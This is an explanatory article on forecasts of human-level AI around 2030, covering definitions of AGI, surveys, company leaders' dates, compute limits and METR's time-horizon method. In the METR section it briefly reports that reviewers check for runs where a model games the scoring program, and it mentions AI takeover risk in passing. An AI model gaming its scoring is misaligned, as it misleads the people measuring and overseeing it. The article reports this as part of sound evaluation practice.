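# Forecasts of human-level AI around 2030, and whether reasoning failures should push them back

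## What human-level AI, a timeline and a reasoning model are

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Most of the field calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many forecasters and heads of AI companies expect it by about 2030, and some now say 2027 or 2028. Critics argue that the date should be later because today's systems still fail at reasoning that people find easy.

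This dispute is partly about evidence and partly about definitions. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Without one, nobody can check such a claim or tell whether a forecast came true.

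### Timelines

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when a stated AI milestone will arrive. The table below shows an invented example, with 100 percentage points divided among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the chance that it arrives very late or never.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
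| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 6% | 44% |
| 2032 | 5% | 49% |
| 2033 | 4% | 53% |
| 2034–2040 | 14% (2% a year) | 67% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% (1% a year) | 87% |
| After 2060, or never | 13% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the author gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2033. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 38%. From the same table, one newspaper could correctly report that the author's most likely year is 2028, another that she gives even odds by 2033, and a third that she doubts it will happen by 2030.

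The figures differ because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now, and that long tail makes the median later than the peak. Real forecasts often have the same shape. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

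Several newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this timing was close to the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the whole team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. When the group released a new model some months later, the newspapers compared its median-based output with the old mode. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares Kokotajlo's old and new medians for AGI, which were 2028 and the end of 2030. Treating 2027 as his old median overstates the change by about a year.

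A median can also mislead when the forecast is conditional. If the imaginary author is asked for her median assuming that the milestone arrives by 2060, the last row of the table drops out. Half of the remaining 87 points is 43.5, and the running total reaches that figure in 2031, so her median moves two years earlier even though her views haven't changed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters, also asks a conditional question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional median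 would fall somewhat later.

### Definitions of human-level AI

A timeline means little unless its author specifies the milestone. The LEAP panel uses a long and fairly strict definition. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, used two shorter ones in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the word AGI because people define it differently, and instead forecasts a series of more precise milestones. Two of these concern work inside AI companies. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes a "minimal" from a "full" AGI in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane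 Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

| Source | Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AGI | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
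| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
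| AI Futures Project | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| The Decoder (Legg) | Minimal AGI | An artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform |
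| The Decoder (Legg) | Full AGI | The agent covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies |

Definitions of human-level AI use different human standards. Legg's minimal AGI has to match an ordinary person. LEAP's AGI has to outdo nine in ten professionals in every office occupation at once, which no human could do. TED-AI has to equal the top experts. Other definitions fall in between. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

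Another large difference between the definitions is whether they include physical work. AI Impacts told its respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to exclude tasks that inherently call for a human, such as sitting on a jury. It did not exclude plumbing or nursing, so its two milestones seem to require capable robots, whereas the LEAP, Legg and TED-AI definitions do not. LEAP also allows a system to cost five times as much as a person, while AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper than one.

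The most striking recent forecasts are about SAR. A company could reach SAR with systems that excel at AI research but remain mediocre at law or accounting, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 is not a forecast of human-level AI. However, the forecasters who predict SAR in 2027 expect automated research to bring TED-AI soon afterwards.

For an argument about reasoning failures, the most important difference is how much failure each definition allows. A system could fail a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still count as AGI for LEAP. TED-AI allows failure in one remote job in twenty, and the wording of high-level machine intelligence allows none. Legg's proposed test is also strict. The system must pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Under that test, one persistent failure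 on a puzzle that most people find easy could block minimal AGI. The same failure would not affect LEAP's date unless it made the system fail more than a tenth of the tasks in some occupation.

### How far the date moves with the definition

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked some about high-level machine intelligence (the "all tasks" wording) and others about full automation of labour (the "all occupations" wording). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. A year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

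The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Respondents may have pictured a "task" as something small and well specified, and an "occupation" as a whole job, including dealing with colleagues and surprises. Much of the gap probably reflects how people respond to questions more than anything about AI.

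Forecasts depended on the form of the question as well as the milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the raw answers. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all tasks gave a median of 20 years. Others were asked for the probability at a fixed number of years, and their median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The gap was wider for occupations. Researchers asked for a number of years put a 50% chance at 70 years, while those asked for a probability gave only 10% at 50 years.

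Adamczewski pooled both milestones and both forms of question and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against quoting the median year alone, partly because it hides how much the researchers disagreed. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. These answers are from October 2023, before the first reasoning models, so the years are out of date, but the sensitivity to wording is still useful to know about.

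Legg's scheme suggests a much smaller effect. He gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. Because he set both thresholds himself, his forecast avoids the inconsistency between groups of respondents. He also expects fast progress, and the faster a forecaster thinks AI is improving, the less time they will expect between thresholds. The choice of definition therefore shifts forecasts by years for people with short timelines, and can shift them by decades for others.

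### From language model to reasoning model

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which developers build in stages. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that was updated in October 2026, describes these stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developers feed it text with a piece missing, typically the next word, and the network predicts the missing piece. A program compares the prediction with the real text and changes the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. This process repeats with trillions of pieces of data. With more computing power, developers can use more parameters and more text, and the network can then learn more abstract patterns.

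A pretrained model continues text, and its continuation of a question is often not a good answer. So developers show samples of its output to human raters and adjust the model's parameters towards the kind of output the raters prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned language models into usable chatbots. But it rewards answers that people find helpful, and an answer that looks helpful may be wrong.

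Developers make a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers. They give the model a problem whose answer a machine can check, such as a mathematics puzzle or writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is correct, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar chains more probable. The process then repeats with another problem.

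Before 2023 this did not seem to work, and simple arithmetic suggests why. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, completes a chain of 20 steps with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 0.99 per step, the figure is about 82%. A weak model so rarely reached the end of a hard problem that the training had almost nothing to reinforce. By 2024 the underlying models were good enough, and OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o to produce o1. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored slightly better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but outsiders with Google cannot. o1 scored 70%, about level with the doctorate holders. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a very simple version of the training. Through the training itself, its model learned to backtrack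 from mistakes and compare hypotheses in its written reasoning.

A "reasoning model" is thus a model trained this way. The critics dispute whether the process inside it deserves the word "reasoning". The method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In business strategy or essay writing, the feedback is slower and noisier. Developers can use another AI as the grader in those subjects, and 80,000 Hours sees signs that the training helps there "at least a bit".

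A trained model's results depend on how long it works on each question. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. Users can also run a model on the same problem 10 or 1,000 times and take the most common answer. Longer thinking and repeated runs both cost money, so a test score partly reflects the tester's budget.

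The harness, which many developers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a way to act. A person states a goal and the model writes a plan. The harness carries out the actions in the plan, such as running a program or opening a web page, and stores the results in memory. The model uses the results to revise the plan, and the loop continues until the job is done or proves impossible. A model in such a loop is called an agent.

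The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, according to the AGI Society, 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. A critic who saw only the lower score might have blamed poor reasoning for failures that mostly disappeared with the adapter.

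### Benchmarks and saturation

GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-3 are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with one another and with humans. It is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

FrontierMath is an example of this cycle. The research group Epoch AI published it in November 2024 as a much harder test than existing mathematics benchmarks. The easiest quarter of its problems are similar to Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the hardest quarter would normally need a specialist in the field. OpenAI's o1 model could solve hardly any of the problems, but in December 2024 the company announced that o1's successor, o3, had solved 25%. Epoch AI later added an even harder set, Tier 4, which GPT-6 Astra saturated in September 2026, little more than a year after the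 set was released. The group has since turned to 50 research problems that no mathematician had solved, with programs to check proposed solutions. By September 2026, it listed six of them as solved by AI.

Saturation also depends on the scoring rule. METR grades a set of software tasks by how long each takes a human expert. When a system has to succeed only half the time, the best models can handle tasks of more than 16 hours, which is beyond what the benchmark can measure. The same models manage tasks of only about three hours at an 80% success rate, where the benchmark can still be used to compare them.

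## The forecasts for 2030 and the rival dates

At the start of December 2026, published forecasts of human-level AI ran from 2027 to about 2050, and some researchers thought it already existed. The AI Futures Project, the LEAP panel and AI Impacts are among the groups that give dates. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. About 1,900 people have answered the main question on general AI at Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who enters one. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with the words "AGI 2027", according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Portfolio's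 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents a newer survey than the one from 2023.

| Forecaster | When stated | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
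| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027, no probability | Lee |
| Sentinel | Reported November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Croxton |
| Benjamin Todd | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 70% before 2036 | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | General AI | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | Metaculus |
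| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AGI | 22% say it exists; 66% say it exists or will within five years | Playtech |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Automation of all occupations | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
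| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### Company leaders and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The table leaves out the heads of the AI companies because they seldom give probabilities. 80,000 Hours has collected dated remarks from three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years at most, if "the exponential continues". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 and of three to five years in January 2025. In June 2026 he said that AGI was only a few years away. Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. By July 2026 he was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now", which gives no checkable milestone or date.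 Shane Legg is more exact and gives at least even odds of minimal AGI, as he defines it, by 2028.

R&D World quotes Greg Brockman as saying earlier in 2026 that the field was "70 to 80% there". He was estimating progress toward AGI, not the probability of reaching it by a given year. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and he expected it to be "jagged", meaning it could do almost any intellectual task on a computer but would still fail at some things people find basic. On that view, embarrassing failures are not evidence against AGI, because he expects AGI to have them too.

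The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much more specific. In its latest update, on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that SAR would most likely arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They say the biggest reason for the change was a report by the research group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly with the help of AI. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

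People who repeat this forecast often leave out two qualifications. First, it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though the group is calling for such a slowdown. Second, the range for TED-AI runs from below 50% to above it, so it would overstate the forecast to say that the group expects AI to outdo every expert in 2027.

Some people who share the group's worries expect SAR a little later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. The magazine Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community still think extreme risks such as an AI takeover are more likely a few years away than a few months.

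Benaich's "AGI 2027" is harder to use. He is unusual in marking his own predictions each year, and he counts one as correct only if all its conditions are met. By that rule, two of his ten predictions from the year before came true, five partly did and three failed. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions and, as Lee notes, no definition, so Benaich will have little to mark it against.

### Dates around 2030

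Benjamin Todd wrote the 80,000 Hours guide that describes how developers train reasoning models. He thinks that the company leaders are too optimistic, but also that a probability below 10% for AGI before 2030 would be clearly overconfident. He sorts the future into three scenarios:

- **Fast, 40%.** AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027. This is roughly what senior staff at the AI companies expect, slowed down a little.
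- **Medium, 30%.** Such systems do not arrive by 2029, and progress slows as chips, electricity and researchers become harder to add. AI still automates coding in the early 2030s, and transformative systems follow before 2036.
- **Other, 30%.** This is mainly a long scenario, in which AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but cannot manage the ill-defined work, lasting months or years, that most professional jobs involve.

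Todd does not state a median, but the scenarios imply one. If the fast scenario ends with 2029 and the medium scenario's 30 percentage points are spread evenly over the six years from 2030 to 2035, the cumulative probability reaches 50% at the end of 2031. This figure is rough, because Todd says his probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They also assume that nobody imposes a major pause.

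Metaculus users give a similar date, with a median of November 2030 for general AI. Their distribution has a long tail toward later dates, with the 25% date less than three years before the median and the 75% date almost six years after it. The median on a separate question about a "weakly general" system is September 2027. Both figures predate METR's November report.

### The later dates

The LEAP panel's median is about twenty years later than that of Metaculus. The panel's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and other events, give 2047, three years earlier than the AI experts. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups give an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' other figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 puts the unconditional median in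 about 2057, far later than the forecasts of AGI around 2030. This calculation is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.

The experts' median forecast is 2050, but many of them evidently expect AI to transform the economy well before it can replace nine in ten professionals in every office job. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would belong in the highest class, alongside the rise of humans.

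AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, when reasoning models were about three months old. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. Their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The odd gap between the two dates had narrowed from 69 years to 56, but the survey team still could not fully explain it.

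Such opinions can go out of date quickly. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent to the same survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI did so in 2026. The date of 2042 is therefore best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

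The Cybernews poll is much more recent, and its results are very different. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% of the researchers said that such a system existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. With 103 respondents, the poll is too small to carry much weight against LEAP or AI Impacts. However, it matters for the argument about reasoning failures because it shows that people can believe today's methods fall short without expecting AGI to come late. According to Playtech, 52% of the respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought that AGI was here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both opinions.

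The best-known sceptics are harder to place in the table. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, gives no year. In spring 2026, he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark" and that this was no longer a minority view. In a lecture that went online in March 2026, he questioned whether AGI was the right goal for now. His position rules out AGI in the next year or two but is equally consistent with 2035 and 2060.

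Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. But in a 2025 interview he said it was "several years" away, not centuries and perhaps not decades. He objects mostly to the method, and his date is closer to Todd's than to LEAP's.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gives the clearest late date among the sceptics. In 2025 he argued for timelines of several decades, although he expects AI to transform society eventually. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031.

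LeCun and Erdil made these statements before the results of 2026, and some opinions from 2025 have changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### The fall in the dates since 2020

Median dates have moved much earlier in six years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at her forecast, describes the discussion in early 2026 as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. AI Impacts' respondents gave dates close to 2060 in both 2016 and 2022. Their date fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the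 Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and to 2042 a year later. The expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and the passing of time accounts for only eight of those 27 years. The fall has not been steady. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and April 2033 a year later, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, before it returned to 2030. Kokotajlo's dates also moved later at the end of 2025, to what he called "around 2030" in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, and then earlier again during 2026. When a group's date moves in the same direction survey after survey, its members have probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence. Mowshowitz similarly thinks people should have made many of the November 2026 revisions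 months earlier.

### Why the groups disagree

The dates differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. On Metaculus, the forecast dates for "weakly general" and "general" AI are three years apart, although many of the same people presumably answered both questions. When Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2026 that AGI had arrived, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like NVIDIA at zero, according to R&D World.

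But the largest gap in the table reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not just different definitions. TED-AI has to match the top experts at virtually everything, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks. Based on performance alone, TED-AI should arrive later. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts give the easier standard a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's further conditions, on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, could plausibly add a few years, but hardly twenty.

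When Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups may disagree less about the next year's test scores than about what those scores will lead to. Much of the dispute between Lifland and Erdil is about whether high benchmark scores soon lead to large effects in the wider world, and a year of benchmark results can do little to settle that.

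Forecasts depend on who makes them, too. 80,000 Hours observes that the people who know most about the technology seem to have the shortest timelines. Their knowledge may lead them to early dates, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. In surveys, selection can make the dates later. AI Impacts finds its respondents through the conferences and journals where they publish, and the leading companies now publish less there. The survey team therefore thinks researchers at those companies are probably under-represented, which would make the combined date later if they have shorter timelines than university researchers.

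The people with the earliest dates also know and read one another. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and gives the example of Cotra, who now works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has issued some of the gravest warnings. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both published new predictions in response to the METR report. Their agreement counts for something, since they could have found the report weak, but it would count for more if they had reached the same date from separate evidence.

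The usual reason for distrusting company leaders' forecasts is that their firms raise money on the promise of AGI. Marcus speaks of a trillion-dollar bet on the idea that AGI is close, and he argues that even people who warn of the dangers have given the companies free publicity. The suspicion is reasonable, but it justifies only a modest discount. When Todd compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress, he found that the company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little. A wish to sell AI also can't explain the AI Futures Project's dates, since its forecasters want the whole industry to pause. Sceptics have an incentive too, because a critic who has said for decades that a method will fail would damage their own reputation by announcing that it has worked.

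Finally, some forecasters know about models and research that outsiders cannot see. This matters more now that companies use their newest systems internally to speed up their own work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before they published their estimate. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it would help competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for such access, and Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and most of the survey respondents in the table answered before it existed.

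About a week after the AI Futures Project's update, OpenAI published richer data on its own research. Many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day and found it valuable. Yet Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. A forecaster who gives OpenAI's figures as much weight as METR's will expect SAR later than the AI Futures Project does.

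## How the dates are calculated

Forecasters who explain their calculations mostly use one of three methods. They estimate how long the inputs to AI research can keep growing, extend a measured trend in what AI can do, or model how much AI will speed up its own development. A reasoning failure affects a different quantity in each calculation, and some hardly depend on reasoning.

### Growth of inputs and the limits around 2030

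AI improves because developers use more computing power, or compute, and find better algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates the gains from both. The compute used to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year. Each year, spending grew about 2.5-fold, chips became about 1.3 times as fast, and developers adapted them better to AI work, which added another factor of about 1.3. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a tenth every two years, or to roughly a third each year. Multiplying the fourfold gain from compute by the threefold gain from algorithms gives twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

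If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, it will grow about 250,000-fold (12⁵) in five years. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that by about 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That would match the increase from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4, which could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

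Research staff have grown too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so even a constant rate of progress requires a growing workforce.

Chips will probably be the first of these inputs to run short. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them. After one more doubling, the supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours considers a case in which ASML's output lets world chip production grow by 20% a year from 2029, while chips become 30% more efficient each year. Compute would then multiply by 1.56 (1.2 × 1.3) each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take more than ten years, compared with about four when compute triples annually.

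Electricity is another limit. Even if chip sales only hold steady, AI chips will use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take them to 40%. Capable researchers will probably start to run short in the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

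If growth in effective compute slows around 2030, the yearly chance of a breakthrough would peak around then. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute human-level AI needs, and spreads her probability evenly over the next ten tenfold increases. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it covers about 1.08 of those increases annually, so she gives each year about an 11% chance. If growth then slows so that two years' progress takes six, each year covers only 0.36 of a tenfold increase, and its chance drops below 4%. 80,000 Hours expects that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to keep progress going, or progress will slow.

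The limits on power and chip production may be less strict than they seem. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, and it could expand much faster if AI were earning trillions.

A reasoning failure is evidence about how much effective compute human-level AI requires, and about whether any amount would be enough without a new method. It does not change how many lithography machines ASML can build. Suppose a failure convinces the invented forecaster that human-level AI requires a hundred times more effective compute than she had assumed. This would delay her date by just under two years if the extra compute is added at today's pace, but by about five and a half years if it is added after the slowdown.

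Reasoning failures could also slow the growth of the inputs. Revenue pays for the next round of training, and customers may not pay for systems they cannot trust. So far, revenue has shown no sign of slowing. 80,000 Hours reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing 5.5-fold a year by the end of September 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

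Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. It uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

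METR then pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by gaming the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as:

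P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

The gap between the two horizons can be very large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58. If the same curve held up to 99% success, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Nobody has measured this, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

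In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all, which he regards as the key problem with generative AI. He is right about the 50% figure. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. This supports using the graph to measure how fast AI is improving, but it does not show that today's systems are reliable.

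The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore consistently fail some tasks even as its horizon rises.

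### Extending the trend to a month of work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had reached a horizon of about 110 minutes. According to 80,000 Hours, the doubling time was seven months before 2024 and has been about four since, which means annual growth has risen from 3.3-fold to eightfold.

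The horizon at 80% success was three hours in September 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours (2,000 working hours a year, divided by 12). The calculation then has three steps:

1. 167 divided by 3 is about 56.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 56 is 5.8, so the horizon has to double 5.8 times.
3. At four months per doubling this takes 23 months and ends in August 2028. At seven months it takes 41 months and ends in early 2030.

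80,000 Hours thinks a model that can do month-long tasks may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. A company could run millions of copies, so even this limited milestone could greatly speed up AI research.

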